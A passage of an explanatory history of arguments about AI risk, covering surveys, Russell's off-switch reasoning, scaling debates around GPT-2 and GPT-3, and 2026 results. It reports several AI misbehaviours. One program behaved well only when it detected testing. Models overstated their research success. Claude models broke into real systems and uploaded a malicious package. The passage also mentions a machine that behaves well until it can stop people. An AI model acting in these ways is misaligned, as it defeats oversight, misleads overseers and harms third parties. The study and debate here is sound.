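Surveys did not settle the matter either. Alexander cited one from 2014 in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, though he warned that people who took the idea seriously might have been more likely to answer. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni later ran his own survey and argued that it refuted Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that Etzioni had ignored Bostrom's actual argument. In a Slate Star Codex post on another survey,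 Alexander pointed out that the researchers' forecasts were inconsistent. They ranked AI research as the hardest job on the list and expected its automation in 80 years, yet they expected the automation of all jobs to take 125 years. He suspected that the wording of the questions had affected the answers.

### A respectable version

Russell made the case at length in *Human Compatible*. Reviewing it on Slate Star Codex in 2020, Alexander called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book" and marvelled that Russell had made the same danger sound normal. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along. Russell started with familiar problems, such as social media programs that pursue clicks over what people really want, and argued that a more capable machine with a badly chosen goal would cause the same kind of problem on a larger scale. His argument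 did not depend on a fast takeoff. He ended his chapter on the debate by quoting Alexander's joke about the skeptics and the believers.

Russell also proposed a remedy. A machine should treat commands as evidence of what its owner wants, and remain unsure about the rest. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of costing 200. On average, going ahead is worth

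0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

If the owner knows which case is true and will switch the robot off before it does harm, letting the owner decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

That reason disappears once the robot is certain. A commenter on the review, ksteel, worried that a machine powerful enough to simulate people would have no doubts to restrain it. Sandpaper26 answered that a machine with an accurate simulation would also know what people want. Alexander's review shows how a machine could be both certain and wrong, which is the dangerous case. If somebody values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, a robot that never considered the day of the week could not learn this from any amount of evidence. Russell admitted that no working system solved this problem.

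The harshest comment came from Hyman Rosen, who called worry about superintelligence "100% bunk" and said people had conned a living out of it. His main argument was that nobody has any idea how to program an intelligence, so nobody can know what would motivate one, and current safety work will be useless. He added that no argument could change his mind, citing epistemic learned helplessness. Said Achmiz objected that the term describes people who hold no opinion because they can't judge the arguments, not people who form a strong opinion and then stop listening.

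A reader called emiliobumachar replied to Rosen's main point by imagining engineers in 2320 who build a superintelligence the size of a building without considering its goals, then save themselves at the last minute by bolting on a box-shaped "Alignment Module". He argued that because this is hard to believe, safety probably has to be part of the design from the start, and people should begin early. He gave a reason why late work might fail, but he didn't address Rosen's doubt that early work can succeed.

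Alexander's own discomfort was tactical. He thought fears about faked videos and biased algorithms were often exaggerated, and that a movement that used them to win support might lose its credibility before the real danger arrived. Zack M. Davis replied in the comments that honesty also matters because readers need accurate information to make up their own minds.

### SneerClub

Some critics preferred ridicule. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* traces the subreddit r/SneerClub to contributors to r/badphilosophy, a forum that mocked bad philosophy, and quotes its slogan, "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". In *Not the critic who counts*, Aaronson listed its targets as the rationalist community, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), futurism and AI risk. He was a target himself and later described his attackers there as "angry, depressed,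 pathetic", so neither his account nor the LessWrong Wiki's is neutral.

The members argued as well as sneered. In one undated discussion, a member cited Cegłowski's talk and argued that rationalists' estimates of the danger were made up, because nobody could derive them from observation, and that money spent on such a threat might be better spent on preventing extinctions or nuclear war. Someone agreed that the evidence was poor, but replied that nobody knew the answers because hardly anyone was studying the questions, which was a reason to pay for research.

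Cegłowski had explained belief in AI risk as a religious impulse, and believers also had theories about skeptics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific skepticism, looked for their root causes and suggested ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Either writer might be right about why some people hold their views, but those views could still be true.

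### Present harms and future ones

In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in *The Washington Post* that people should fear AI as it already was, warning about unemployment, surveillance and damage to democracy. He concluded that everyone should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared this to saying that climate change causes wildfires now, so nobody need worry about famine in 2100. He also looked up a paper Acemoglu had cited, in which Acemoglu and his co-authors found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for other jobs, but detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

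Acemoglu's article makes more sense as a claim that people can only worry about so much, and that superintelligence was getting too large a share of their attention. That claim requires one worry to crowd out the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander argued that whether this happens varies and is hard to measure. For example, concern about police brutality probably increases concern about police fabricating evidence. Neither writer had data on whether fear of superintelligence reduced concern about present harms.

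Some readers attacked the comparison with climate change. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Eugene Norman argued that future warming is the same process as present warming, only further along, whereas narrow AI, which does one kind of task, would never turn into superintelligence because algorithms do not become self-aware. Chris Thomas agreed that algorithms lack the necessary parts. Alexander replied that programs already beat people at chess and Go without self-awareness. He also distinguished a program that has learned one task from the method it learned by. A formula for granting parole will never play chess, but the learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero worked for Go, chess and shogi. He expected such methods to keep becoming more general. The language models of the following years supported that prediction, though general systems are not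 necessarily dangerous.

A commenter called Dionysus made a better objection, because it granted that the danger might be real. He imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who notices that gunpowder weapons keep improving, correctly predicts that they will one day destroy whole cities, and founds a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The committee could have done nothing about nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered uranium, and the city would have done better to worry about Ottoman cannons. Alexander answered that such comparisons only reflect what the people making them already assume, since superintelligence might turn out to be like the cannons rather than the nuclear weapons.

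He gave a more useful answer to Lizard Man, who wanted to concentrate on present problems. He said researchers could already study small versions of future problems. In one experiment, a program had learned to recognise when it was being tested and behaved well only then. This kind of work can help if future AI systems resemble those of 2021, but Dionysus was right if they differ as much as a nuclear bomb differs from a cannon.

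DYoshida complained that believers spoke as if AI would transform everything within five or ten years, but when he challenged them, they said that even a small chance of disaster was worth studying. Alexander cited Metaculus, a forecasting website, which gave a 25% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that such a catastrophe would involve AI. Together these imply about a 6% chance of a global catastrophe involving AI this century, which is enough to justify research but not the confident talk DYoshida had heard. People who accept the 6% can still disagree about how to weigh it against harm that is certain and already happening, such as China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, which Alexander also condemned. That part of the dispute with Acemoglu is about values, while Norman, Thomas and Dionysus disagreed with Alexander about facts.

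### "Death with Dignity"

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. On 1 April he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that humanity survives. Each doubling of the odds earns one point, so raising p from 50% to 67% earns as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%.

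Measuring points in log odds rather than probability changes how the work feels, because someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still score as many points as anyone else. It doesn't change which plan is best, since whatever raises the probability also raises the log odds.

The date left some readers unsure whether he meant it. Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that only the title and the last answer were jokes. One LessWrong reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked for advice on coping, while another thought it would spur some people to act.

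A reply on LessWrong, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It rejected only the state of mind Yudkowsky recommended, calling it "demotivating and depressing" and therefore unlikely to improve those odds. In card games, a losing player who plays to their outs looks for the few cards that could still win and plays to benefit if one turns up.

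Yudkowsky had warned against something close to this. He wrote that people who assume one piece of good luck because they are doomed without it tend to assume another when the next problem appears. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, has a one in a thousand chance of working. He wanted people to keep the real odds in mind and be ready for good luck they had not predicted.

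## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the dispute over scaling

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained only to predict the next word of a text. Alexander's readers could now argue about a real program rather than the hypothetical machines Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in the blog post *GPT-2* (2019), the program had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse and released a smaller one. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters.

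A language model such as GPT-2 writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Web pages contain translations, summaries and answers to questions, so a model that predicts their text well has to learn something about translating, summarising and answering. Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI (2019) thought this was a promising way to build systems that learn tasks from examples in ordinary text. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt, with no further training.

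### Dreams and homework

Alexander thought GPT-2 worked somewhat like a brain. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, on Slate Star Codex, he described the brain as a machine that constantly predicts what it will sense next. GPT-2's attempt at a battle from *The Lord of the Rings* had the right characters and speeches, but people appeared and vanished, and the number of magic rings kept changing. He compared this to a dream, in which the brain keeps predicting without outside information to correct it. He admitted that he did not understand the neuroscience well, and that bad prediction might simply look dreamlike.

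A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended the internet into a slurry. Alexander replied the next day, in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, that people do the same thing but blend more finely. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and an even better one changes the whole structure. Someone who understands the idea well enough to express it in any words is no longer a plagiarist. On this view, GPT-2 differed from a human writer only in degree. The comparison makes it plausible that copying and understanding lie on one scale, but it doesn't show that more training would move a program along it.

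*GPT-2* objected that influencing human affairs through text takes a social actor with interests of its own, and that the model was not an early form of one. On Slate Star Codex, a commenter named jp pointed out that a person can work out how many legs a dog has by picturing one and counting, while GPT-2 had only text about dogs to draw on. The commenter expected that such programs would need pictures or some other contact with the world before they could write coherently.

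Others compared GPT-2 with students. One commenter, whom others took to be Scott Aaronson, thought its essay on the American Civil War read like C or D work. Another, aristides, thought it would get a B in an ordinary high school class. AISec, who worked in the field, expected that researchers would probably add a component within a couple of years to track which characters were alive and what each was doing. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept nearly the same design and made the model more than 100 times larger.

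### The scaling hypothesis

Alexander's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*, published on 10 June 2020, described GPT-3 as a bigger version of GPT-2. He reported that two writers he trusted, Gwern and nostalgebraist, disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 meant, and said he didn't know enough to decide between them. He deleted his blog less than two weeks later.

Both writers had worked extensively with GPT-2. Gwern had used it to write poetry, and nostalgebraist had trained it to run a Tumblr account. Just after the GPT-3 paper came out, nostalgebraist (2020) called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". Gwern thought it was important for that reason, because he had expected the benefits of size to start running out at around 100 billion parameters and they hadn't.

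*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by Gwern, argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge, he argued, because it is the easiest way to predict everything in the data. He illustrated this with rough figures for a program's error in predicting text, measured in bits per character. A program that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" lowers the error to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the program's sentences start to make sense.

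People score about 0.7 bits. A good program differs from a person mostly in making rare mistakes, such as writing that ice cream "melts" in a freezer or that a dead character speaks. Always using the right pronoun for a character would improve a program's average score by less than 0.02 bits. Gwern concluded that the last small improvements require the most understanding.

He also used a formula from OpenAI's research, which relates a model's average error L to the computing power C used to train it:

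L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73. A model trained with 1,000 times as much computing would have an error of 1.24, which is 28% lower. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by only about 10%.

Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, but he gave GPT-2's figure in bits and GPT-3's in the larger units used in the formula. In the same units, the error fell by about 25%, from about 2.3 to 1.73. The correction helps his argument, because if a 25% reduction brought all of GPT-3's new abilities, a further 28% reduction might bring at least as many.

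The formula predicts a model's error but not its abilities, and Gwern admitted that nobody knew what a model with an error of 1.24 would be able to do. He had long found the general argument too much like a magic trick. Reaching human performance might take more text than exists, or the program might go on memorising facts without learning to reason. In an extrapolation he called "irresponsible", he estimated that matching people at predicting text would take 2.2 million times as much computing as GPT-3. That would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, or about $1 billion in 2038 if costs halved every 16 months.

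Gwern thought other laboratories had the money to build much larger models but lacked the conviction. He believed DeepMind expected to assemble intelligence piece by piece from the right algorithms, and he considered an arms race unlikely. By contrast, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones predicted in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a LessWrong post of July 2020, that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on a timescale of months. An overhang exists when developers could already build much more capable AI but haven't tried.

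Nine months later no company had announced a project of that size, and Jones called the post "shrill". The race did eventually come, so Jones was wrong about the timing and Gwern was wrong about the outcome. In an October 2025 editor's note on Gwern's page, the answer to whether GPT-3 would start a race is "Roughly, yes".

### A model 100 times larger

People were having the same argument on Reddit. One example is the saved thread, possibly from another subreddit, that begins with jadecitrusmint's rumour that GPT-3's successor would be 100 to 1,000 times larger and would arrive in a year or so.

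A participant named lupnra calculated that if GPT-3 had cost about $4 million to train, a model 100 times larger would cost $400 million, a large part of the $1 billion that OpenAI had received from investors. Another, marcogiglio, expected computer chips to become 10 to 20 times faster within five years, which would reduce the bill to between $20 million and $40 million if chip prices stayed the same.

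marcogiglio hoped to gain another factor of 100 by spending ten times as much and training for ten times as long. On rented computers these are partly the same thing, because longer training costs more. The estimate also assumes that the larger model would learn from no more text than GPT-3 did, since the computing needed grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Gwern, who took part in the thread, reminded marcogiglio that better algorithms were also making training cheaper, a saving that lupnra had deliberately left out of the $400 million.

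OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3, and Sam Altman said the following month that training it had cost more than $100 million. The rumoured date was too early, and the cost estimate of $20 million to $40 million was too low. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, so outsiders could not check the prediction of a hundredfold increase.

Commenters in the thread disagreed mainly about whether such a model could want anything. jadecitrusmint argued that somebody would have to "add" a will. In their view, even a model 100,000 times larger would converse perfectly but have no desires or lasting identity, and so could not make real inventions. marcogiglio replied that a network might develop goals and a memory if they helped it predict the next word.

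Yosarian2 suggested that the question might not matter in practice, because a program that predicts what someone with a goal would do next may act as if it had that goal. haas_n mentioned an experiment in which GPT-3 was worse at passing for human in a Turing test when the tester addressed it as an AI, and called this deliberate. kaj_sotala corrected this, saying that GPT-3 was making its best prediction as usual and predicted that an AI in a story would answer badly. This explanation supports Yosarian2's suggestion because it accounts for behaviour that looks motivated without assuming a motive.

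Gwern later took the idea further in an appendix to his essay, arguing that an accurate enough simulation of an agent is an agent. His example was SayCan, a robot that used a language model to plan how to find a can of Coke and bring it to somebody. It could do this whether or not it wanted the Coke. He added that people had connected GPT-3 to web browsers almost as soon as OpenAI gave them access.

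Participants also disagreed about whether a program trained on human writing could become better than humans. haas_n thought it could not, because training penalizes answers that people would not give, and thought it would need a goal that does not depend on human opinion, such as winning at Go. visarga agreed that it would need a simulator in which to try new things. marcogiglio answered that textbooks and scientific papers describe facts about the world, so a program that predicted them well enough might be able to produce new proofs. These views are compatible, because a program could learn mathematics from books and still need a way to tell a correct new proof from one that only sounds right.

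### Marcus and the mistakes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought the approach was missing something. In his January 2020 essay for The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he presented GPT-2 as a test of the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. Marcus believed that people are born with some basic concepts, such as the concept of a physical object. He showed that GPT-2 could not add one trophy to two, and that it gave English as the fluent language of somebody who grew up in Hamburg. After GPT-3 came out, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list of its mistakes.

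In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, Alexander tried the same questions on a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them. He gave it 4.5 out of six on the questions that the first GPT-3 had failed. The first GPT-3 had declared a man dead after he drank cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, while the newer version had him take a sip to see how it tasted.

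Alexander blamed some of the remaining mistakes on the questions. The program completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which is reasonable because Americans rarely tell one another that they speak English. When he asked instead for the person's first language, it answered "English".

His test favours the newer model somewhat. These programs choose words partly at random, and Marcus had chosen questions that the older model got wrong, so it might have got some of them right on a second try. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, which continued with GPT-4. A later post by one of Alexander's readers, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3.

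One reader of the blog argued that GPT-3 could not predict what happens when someone stirs a drink with a cigarette, because nobody had ever written about it. Another pointed to Alexander's test, in which GPT-3's answer was that the ash made the lemonade more bitter and the drinker poured it away. A third complained that a wet cigarette would fall apart and fill the glass with tobacco.

Marcus replied that he and Davis could still easily make such systems fail. He offered to bet that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to win. He had claimed only that the next model would fix most of the particular mistakes people complained about, and had accepted that Marcus might be right that the systems lacked something.

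The two therefore agreed about most of what would happen but disagreed about what it would mean. A list of failures collected after a model's release can't settle that disagreement, because a determined critic will always find some. Asking each new model the same questions, chosen in advance, would at least show whether mistakes were becoming rarer.

Alexander bet a reader named Vitor that image programs would learn to put the right objects in the right places within three years. Three months later, he announced that he had won. He withdrew the claim after readers found errors in the pictures, but won the bet in 2025.

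### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Alexander's April 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* described a disagreement over whether any further improvement in larger models would come steadily or in a sudden leap. Paul Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it, which would give people time to notice and respond. Yudkowsky expected much less warning, and found it surprising how suddenly the GPT models had appeared.

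GPT-3's large advance over GPT-2 does not settle whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters, so abilities could rise smoothly with size and still jump from one release to the next. Readers of the blog made a similar point about AlphaGo. Progress may have looked steady at DeepMind, but the public saw a machine suddenly beat a champion. One reader thought this made Christiano's view useless, since somebody can always find a measure afterwards that gives a straight line. This criticism applies less to OpenAI's work on scaling, because its researchers had published an earlier version of the formula a few months before GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the trend. But the formula predicted only the error, and dangerous abilities could still jump suddenly while the error fell smoothly.

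Christiano and Yudkowsky found one event to which they gave different odds. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached that level, solving five of the six problems. Since Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, somebody who had considered the two equally reliable should now favour him by at least two to one. This is modest evidence, and it concerns the speed of AI progress in mathematics more than whether AI will suddenly start to improve itself.

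### Invention and obedience in 2026

Later models have produced new ideas. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson discussed a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and clarified them.

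This counts against jadecitrusmint, who had bet that a much larger model still could not invent anything, and in favour of marcogiglio, who had expected new proofs. It does not refute haas_n and visarga, because scaling was only part of the explanation. Since GPT-3, developers have trained models to predict human text and also by having them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, which is close to the simulator that visarga wanted.

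Models did worse at inventing ways to improve AI. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two of them to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their success. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

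Christiano had predicted a period in which AI was mediocre at this kind of work, and these results fit his forecast better than Yudkowsky's, though they don't show how long the period will last. The contrast with the network algorithm also lends some support to haas_n, since a proof is either right or wrong, while finding out whether a new training method works takes slow, expensive experiments.

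*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents relevant to whether a model can be dangerous without a will. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

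The four cases support Yosarian2 and Gwern more than jadecitrusmint, who had expected harm only from people using the models or from side effects. The models did harm that nobody had asked for, and it makes little difference whether they wanted to. But jadecitrusmint was partly right that somebody would have to add a will, because developers had by then trained their models to pursue tasks, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-3. Alexander's FAQ described a machine that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. The four cases are poor evidence for that scenario, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them.
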